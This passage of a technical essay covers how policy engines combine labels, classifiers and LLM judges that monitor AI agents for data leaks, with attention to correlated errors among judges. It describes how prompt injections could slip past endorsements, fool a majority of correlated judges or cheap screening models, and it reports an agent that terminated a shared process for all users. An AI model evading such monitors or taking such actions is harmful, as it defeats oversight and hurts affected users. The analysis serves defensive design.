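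Confidentiality labels often come from a DLP service, which makes them judged facts with that service's error rates. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES by default treats the tool's output as untrusted and public, which Microsoft describes as failing closed. Treating the output as untrusted is cautious, but treating it as public is not, because if the tool reads salary records, the limit on confidential data won't stop them from leaving.

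The reply is only partly right, because labelling text by its source is easier than detecting an attack. The operator has to judge who can write to a source, and can do so before an attacker writes anything there. Rewording an injection doesn't change the label of the page it is on.

Exceptions to strict labels are harder to defend. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that these labels prevent agents from following outside documentation or releasing selected sensitive information, which they sometimes have good reason to do. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate language model decides whether to allow such releases. It receives the protected records and the proposed output, and answers "SAFE" only if the two are unrelated in meaning. This judge doesn't see the attacker's original text, but that text may have shaped the output it sees. A "SAFE" answer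 also releases output that the labels would have blocked, which breaks the monotonicity condition.

Kolluri and colleagues let people decide on exceptions. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a text, which changes its label to "trusted". If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if the user overlooks an injected eleventh job, the agent can carry that out too without asking again. The experiments don't measure this risk because they assume that the user always stops a malicious action. In Yan's study, however, participants let many overreaching actions through.

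## Combining several sources

A user's endorsement of a text is evidence, like the labels, the detectors' findings and the judges' answers. An operator who collects several of these for one email needs to combine them into one verdict, and the simplest way is to count alarms.

### Any, all, or k of n

Suppose a DLP service and a trained classifier both inspect the participants' list. The policy rule can stop the email if either raises an alarm, or only if both do. With $n$ detectors, it can require at least $k$ alarms. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how networks of sensors reach a joint decision, treats all of these as one rule with different thresholds. "Either" is $k = 1$, "all" is $k = n$, and for a majority $k$ is the smallest whole number above $n/2$.

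Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of leaks and wrongly flag 5% of harmless emails, and their errors are independent. A rule that needs an alarm from either detector misses a leak only when both miss it, so it catches $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of leaks, but it also flags $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$ of harmless emails. A rule that needs both alarms catches $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of leaks and flags $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$ of harmless emails. With a third detector of the same quality, a rule that needs two of three alarms catches 97.2% and flags 0.7%, which is better than a single detector on both measures. If one of the three is down and the rule still needs two alarms, the detection rate falls to 81%, so Abdelkader and colleagues adjust the threshold to the number of findings that arrived.

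Two detectors often fail on the same files, for example because neither reads hidden sheets. Suppose each detector has detection rate $d$ and false-positive rate $f$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always err together. The chance that both raise an alarm is $d^2 + \rho d(1-d)$ for a leak and $f^2 + \rho f(1-f)$ for a harmless email.

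| Rule | Leaks caught, independent | Harmless flagged, independent | Leaks caught, $\rho = 0.5$ | Harmless flagged, $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Either | 99% | 9.75% | 94.5% | 7.4% |
| Both | 81% | 0.25% | 85.5% | 2.6% |

Correlation makes both rules perform more like a single detector. An operator who chose the "both" rule to get rid of false alarms would see about ten times as many as if the detectors were independent.

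### Hard rules that override a model

Counting how many sources agree gives each one the same weight, which makes little sense when one of them is a recorded fact. Policy engines therefore let some rules override all others, as with `forbid` in Cedar and "deny-overrides" in XACML. When the deny rules depend on detectors, any one match is enough to deny, so each new deny rule adds its own false alarms.

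Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe from a workflow software company, applies the idea to a language model's answer. The model sorts user-submitted text into "safe", "review" or "block". Fixed rules then check the text for email addresses, phone numbers and banned keywords, and change the answer to "block" if any are present. In the example, the model rates a product review "safe" even though it invites readers to email an address. The rule changes the answer to "block", and the log entry for the override includes the model's original answer and reasoning.

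The hard rule can override the model only to block, so the stricter of the two results always applies. An injection in the text therefore cannot make the system publish an address that the pattern recognises. The pattern would miss an address spelled out in words, and then only the model could block it. If the model blocks something wrongly, no hard rule can reverse the decision.

The recipe's code returns a model's "block" without running the hard rules, so the log doesn't show whether a rule would have matched too. An operator who counted overrides to see whether the keyword list was still useful would therefore undercount its matches. Running the rules first would fix this and save some calls to the model, but the log would no longer include the model's verdict on inputs that a rule blocks.

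### Weighting by likelihood ratio

Between a plain count and an outright override lies weighting. Bayes' theorem gives the weights. An alarm multiplies the odds that an email is a leak by $d/f$, and silence multiplies them by $(1-d)/(1-f)$. If the sources err independently, the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add up:

$$\Lambda = \sum_{\text{alarms}} \ln\frac{d_i}{f_i} + \sum_{\text{silent}} \ln\frac{1-d_i}{1-f_i}.$$

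The rule compares $\Lambda$ with a threshold. Chair and Varshney solved this problem in 1986, according to *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992). If the errors are independent and the error rates are known, no other rule does better with the same yes-or-no findings. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) adds that the operator needs to know the base rate and how heavily to weigh each of the two errors, because these set the threshold.

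Suppose the DLP service is a pattern matcher that catches 40% of leaks but flags 0.1% of harmless emails, while the classifier still catches 90% and flags 5%. The matcher's ratio is 400 when it flags an email and 0.6 when it doesn't, and the classifier's ratios are 18 and 0.11. At a base rate of 0.1%, an email that only the matcher flags has a 4.0% chance of being a leak, and one that only the classifier flags has a 1.1% chance. A vote would treat the two emails alike. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) rearranges the formula so that each source needs a single weight, larger for more reliable sources, and the remaining constants move into the threshold.

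The formula goes wrong when the sources share errors. For the two equal detectors from the first table, again at a base rate of 0.1%:

| Findings | Probability of a leak, independent | Probability of a leak, $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both raise an alarm | 24.5% | 3.2% |
| Only one does | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| Neither does | 0.001% | 0.006% |

A single detector's alarm would give 1.8%. A second alarm from a correlated detector raises that to only 3.2%, which a rule that assumes independence would overstate almost eightfold. The middle row, where the detectors disagree, doesn't change, so with this kind of correlation the operator misreads the detectors only when they agree.

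The 1992 article extends the rule to dependent detectors by adding correlation terms for every pair, triple and larger group. Five detectors need 26 such terms for leaks and 26 for harmless emails, far too many to estimate from a few dozen known leaks. *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018) reports a simulated case with highly correlated data in which the Chair–Varshney rule, which ignores these correlations, did worse than random guessing.

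*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) derives when a weighted sum of judges' votes is still the best rule. Its model gives each pair of judges a coupling, meaning a tendency to vote alike. If the couplings are the same for leaks and harmless emails, a weighted sum is still best, though its weights must be corrected. If they differ, the best rule also needs terms for pairs of judges, because agreement between judges is then evidence in itself. In an extreme case, each judge answers "leak" half the time whatever the email contains, but the judges answer alike only when there is a leak. Such votes are useless to a rule that assumes independence, however many judges there are, while a rule that measures agreement becomes almost perfect as judges are added. In a three-judge example, assuming independence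 leads to the wrong answer with near-certainty, even with the correct error rates for every judge.

With two or three sources, an operator can use a cruder method, treating each combination of findings as a single finding and counting how often it occurs among labelled leaks and among harmless emails. This is manageable with two detectors, which have four combinations, but not with ten, which have 1,024.

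### Dawid–Skene: source accuracy without labels

All these weights need error rates, and error rates normally need labelled emails. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates them from the sources' answers alone:

1. Take the majority answer for each email as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each source's error rates against that guess.
3. Use those rates to recompute the probability of each answer for every email.
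4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

It sounds circular, but the pattern of agreement does contain the information. Suppose three sources are each equally accurate on leaks and harmless emails and err independently. A and B agree on 74% of emails, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If $c$ is twice a source's accuracy minus 1, independence implies that two sources agree with probability $(1 + c_1c_2)/2$. The three products are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

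$$c_A = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8,$$

which makes A 90% accurate. B comes out at 80% and C at 70%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit the same figures, so the operator has to assume that the sources are mostly right.

Now suppose B and C are the same 70% accurate model under two names, with A still at 90%. B and C always agree, and each agrees with A on 66% of emails. The same calculation estimates accuracy at 100% for B and C and 66% for A. The best source gets the lowest rating because it disagrees with two copies of a worse one. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which also models judges' reliability without labels, warns that better agreement doesn't mean shared biases are gone.

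Dawid–Skene also needs plenty of shared cases. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) had five language models rate summaries and compared the combined ratings with human ones. With 1,600 summaries, Dawid–Skene reached a rank correlation of 0.555 with the human ratings, against 0.521 for a plain average. With 50 summaries, the two were almost equal, at 0.529 and 0.526. On a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene must estimate a 25-cell table for every judge. Ahn's alternative uses five parameters per judge, one for how sharply the ratings follow quality and four for the boundaries between grades, and reached 0.550 with 50 summaries.

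A yes-or-no question needs fewer parameters, but an unlabelled sample contains hardly any leaks. The method finds whichever hidden division best explains the answers, so it could easily separate emails with tables from emails without them, instead of leaks from non-leaks.

Even a few labels are therefore useful. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that using them to calibrate the whole panel usually works better than using them to rank the judges by accuracy and drop the worst.

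### Dempster–Shafer and strong conflict

Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, has room for "cannot tell". Each source spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of possible answers, and whatever it leaves on the set of all answers counts as ignorance. To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies their weights pair by pair and assigns each product to the answers the two sets share. Pairs with nothing in common add up to the conflict $K$. The rule discards them and scales up the rest:

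$$m(A) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C).$$

The scaling can produce absurd results, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out in 1979. Suppose events@harbour-hall.example could belong to the venue, an attacker or a caterer. One judge assigns 0.99 to the venue and 0.01 to the caterer. Another assigns 0.99 to an attacker and 0.01 to the caterer. The caterer is the only answer to which both judges give any weight, so after discarding a conflict of 0.9999, the rule assigns the caterer a weight of 1, even though each judge gave it only 0.01.

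Multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same result here, because the zeros cause the problem. If each judge moves 0.10 of its weight from its favourite to "cannot tell", the venue and the attacker get about 0.47 each and the caterer 0.01, which is a fair summary of two sources that contradict each other. A policy rule can also escalate whenever $K$ exceeds some limit, whatever the combined weights are. However, Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are independent, so it does not correct for errors they share.

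### How often language models make the same mistake

Everything so far depends on how strongly real models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard, with more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some of this agreement may be due to questions with one tempting wrong answer, but the models' errors are still correlated in those cases.

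Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Their measure corrects for the fact that accurate models agree often anyway:

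$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the agreement expected of independent models with the same accuracy. (Their full version uses the models' probabilities instead of only their final answers.) Two independent judges that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions agree on 82% of cases. If they agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5, which is exactly the correlation in the tables above. A difference of nine points in agreement is easy to overlook.

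Goel and colleagues also had nine judges mark other models' free-text answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after a correction for accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). If the same holds for tool calls, a judge from another company could still favor an agent that resembles it.

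### What an extra judge adds

Two studies from 2026 measured whole panels. Both convert the average error correlation $\bar\rho$ among $n$ judges into an effective number of independent votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another and on choosing the better of two responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels, including one of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of responses.

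| Panel and task | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, 9 judges, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| Kohli, 9 judges, response pairs | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% |
| Hossain, 5 open-weight models, 2 prompts each | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| Hossain, GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Hossain, 6 frontier and 5 open-weight judges | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

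As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\bar\rho$, so a panel of judges like Kohli's can never be worth more than about 2.6 independent judges, however large it is. Five already provide 1.96. Adding a fourth frontier judge with the same correlation to the GPT, Claude and Grok panel would raise its effective votes from 1.41 to 1.49 and its cost by a third. That panel's correlation is uncertain (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68) because judges that are right 92% of the time make only about 32 errors each in 400 cases.

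A panel's number of effective votes doesn't measure its accuracy. The ten open-weight judges had more than twice as many effective votes as the three frontier models but were right far less often. (Their 60.3% accuracy counts ties as errors, and 13% of the pairs were ties.) A panel combining both groups did slightly worse than the three frontier models alone on the response pairs in the table, but better on 300 pairs about safety, where it was right 71.3% of the time and they were right 68.0%. An operator with one good judge should probably compare a second candidate's errors with the first judge's before paying for it. A fairly accurate model that makes different errors may be a better choice than the most accurate one.

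In Kohli's test, the best single judge did as well as the panel or better. Its accuracy was 71.8% on the sentence pairs in the table and 84.2% on another set of sentences, where the panel's was 77.7%. Weighting the judges changed little. Dawid–Skene lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%, and weights based on known accuracy raised it to 72.2%. At best, these methods closed 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Having judges write out their reasoning before answering and keeping only the best judge from each family both increased the correlation among judges.

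The sentence pairs were ambiguous by design, and an "error" meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. But the correlation was just as high on the response pairs, which have definite answers.

Hossain and colleagues add that the average correlation can mislead. If a weakness affects only some of the judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable. For example, a prompt injection that works on three judges out of five would decide every vote, and no measurement on ordinary emails would have predicted it.

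### Classifier scores inside logical rules

Voting combines several answers to the same question. Often the sources answer different questions, such as whether the file reveals an illness and whether the recipient is outside the company, and a policy rule combines the answers using logic. The rule normally converts each score to true or false first. *R²-Guard* (2024) instead encodes its safety rules in a probabilistic graphical model, so the result reflects the uncertainty in the scores.

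A toy version shows the difference. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.7 that the file contains health data, and the recipient is certainly outside the company. The rule states that health data sent outside is a leak in 90% of cases and that other outside emails are leaks in 1%. The probability of a leak is then

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.01 \approx 0.63.$$

An ordinary rule with a threshold of 0.5 would treat the health data as a fact and return the same verdict for scores of 0.51 and 0.99, while the graphical model would give 0.46 and 0.89. But for the graphical model, somebody has to specify the rules and how the categories relate to each other, which *R²-Guard* acknowledges takes human effort.

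*ShieldAgent* (2025) is closer to a policy engine, since it checks an agent's actions. At each step it extracts statements about the action from the agent's output, retrieves the rules that concern them, and decides whether each statement is true. It then generates code to check every rule formally and explains any violation. But the final decision comes from probabilistic inference over the results, so a violation established by the code counts toward the verdict without settling it, unlike Temporal's override. For a rule like "no file labelled confidential leaves the company", most operators would want the override.

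### Cheap checks first

A cascade saves compute by screening every call with a lightweight source and running a larger one only on the calls the first source flags. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* describes Trust-or-Escalate, a cascade of judges that uses the lightweight judge's calibrated confidence to determine when to defer to a larger one.

A cascade that sends only the calls flagged by a cheap screen to an expensive judge, and allows the rest, applies the "both must agree" rule at a lower cost. In the base-rate example of 100,000 calls with 100 leaks, a screen that catches 98% of leaks and flags 10% of harmless calls sends 10,088 calls to the judge. If the judge costs 50 times as much per call as the screen, the total bill is about 12% of what it would be with the judge on every call. A judge that catches 95% of leaks and flags 2% of harmless calls would, on its own, catch 95 leaks and raise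 about 2,000 false alarms. With independent errors, the cascade catches 93 leaks and raises 200 false alarms. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, false alarms rise to about 1,460, which removes most of the improvement. The savings stay the same because they depend only on how many calls the screen passes to the judge.

Later checks cannot catch a leak that the screen misses, so the operator should set the screen's threshold low. An attacker also needs to fool only the cheap screening model.

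In October 2026, the data company Snowflake described Dangerous Agent Activity Detection, a cascade that reads agents' whole trajectories (their sequences of steps) and alerts security staff. A lightweight model screens each trajectory, and a stronger reasoning model assesses the flagged ones with extra context, such as the person's role and permissions. Both models return a decision, supporting evidence, a short reason and a confidence score in a fixed format, which would suit a policy rule well.

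Snowflake tried the detector for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions by staff who test systems by attacking them. It found risky activity by all of them at first, but raised no alerts once it took their authorised scope into account. In about 12,000 trajectories from ordinary engineers, it flagged three people. One case was a real problem, in which an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared workspace. The other two were harmless development work that looked like network mapping.

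Context evidently removes false alarms, but these trials did not measure a detection rate. Snowflake had three reasoning models review every trace, including those the detector had passed, and a person decided when the models disagreed. But given the evidence that models share errors, all three could well have judged a dangerous trace harmless, and then no person would have looked at it.

The detector can also use signals from OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, an automated offline review that doesn't require OpenAI to retain the customer's content. Snowflake, which helped design that service, expects the signals to increase confidence in detections but reports no measurement. An operator who uses both has to avoid counting one finding twice. If the reasoning model's input already includes OpenAI's signal, a rule that adds the signal to the model's answer uses it once directly and once through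 the model. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 18 could then be weighted as if its ratio were as high as 324 (18 × 18).

### Disagreement as a reason to escalate

With both Snowflake's reviewers and Dempster's $K$, disagreement is a cue to involve a person. In Kohli's test, the panel was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1% when they didn't. Sending every disputed item to a person would have covered about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, but would have meant reviewing 681 of the 1,000 items. The other 29 or so errors were unanimous. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, but 9.1% were. Agreement alone is therefore a poor reason to skip human review, even though disagreement is a good reason to escalate.

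The costs from the earlier section determine how to handle each combination of alarms from the two correlated detectors. With a reviewer who misses 5% of leaks, review was cheapest when the probability of a leak was between 0.11% and 7.3%. That probability is 0.19% after one alarm and 3.2% after two, so a person should review the email in either case. An operator who assumed the detectors were independent would calculate 24.5% for two alarms and deny the email without review. Single alarms make the review queue long and tedious, since about 4,750 of every 100,000 calls would have exactly one alarm and only nine of those would be leaks.

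The reason the sources disagree also matters. When a stored label contradicts a fresh finding, the label's date may explain the disagreement better than a third opinion on the cells would. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) tries to estimate the reliability of each panel decision without labels, by modelling how the answers vary across items, judges and small changes to the input. Such an estimate could rank the queue better than a count of dissenting votes. However, a decision would presumably still look reliable if all the judges made the same error every time.

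### Weights in the rule or in a scoring step

The operator can write the weights into the policy itself. For the pattern matcher and the classifier, the logarithms of the four likelihood ratios would look like this in Rego:

```
# Illustration
weights := {
  "pattern":    {"alarm": 5.99, "silent": -0.51},
  "classifier": {"alarm": 2.89, "silent": -2.25}
}

found := [w |
  some source, values in weights
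  w := values[input.annotations[source].finding]
]

score := sum(found) if count(found) == count(weights)
```

The last condition leaves the score undefined if a finding is missing, since Rego would otherwise add up only the findings that were present. A reviewer can see every weight, and an auditor can recompute the score from two stored words. But the reviewer probably can't tell whether 2.89 is right, because that number depends on error rates that drift, and nothing in the policy file shows when it is out of date.

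Two yes-or-no sources can produce only four scores: 8.88, 3.74, 2.38 and −2.76. Any set of thresholds therefore gives each combination of answers a fixed verdict, and the policy can list those verdicts without the arithmetic, as in "deny if both, escalate if one, allow if neither". Anyone in the company can read a policy in that form and object to it. The statistics still help in choosing the four verdicts.

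This stops working with ten judges or with scores instead of alarms. A separate scoring step can then use correlations and fresh labels to return one calibrated probability. The danger, as with the judge that answered "authorised", is that a change to the scoring model changes the policy without any edit to the policy file. The evidence record should therefore contain the individual findings and the scoring model's version as well as the probability. A new version should go through the same comparison on stored cases as a new detector.

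The rate at which two detectors fail together is measured, so it fits better in the scoring step, where someone can update it. The company's decision about how many wrong denials it will accept to stop one leak belongs in the rule, as a threshold that a manager can approve. Hard denials based on recorded facts should stay outside the score. Otherwise, as with NIST's trust algorithm, reassuring findings could outweigh a "confidential" label. If those findings come from models that share their errors, one well-chosen sentence in a file may be enough to produce all of them.
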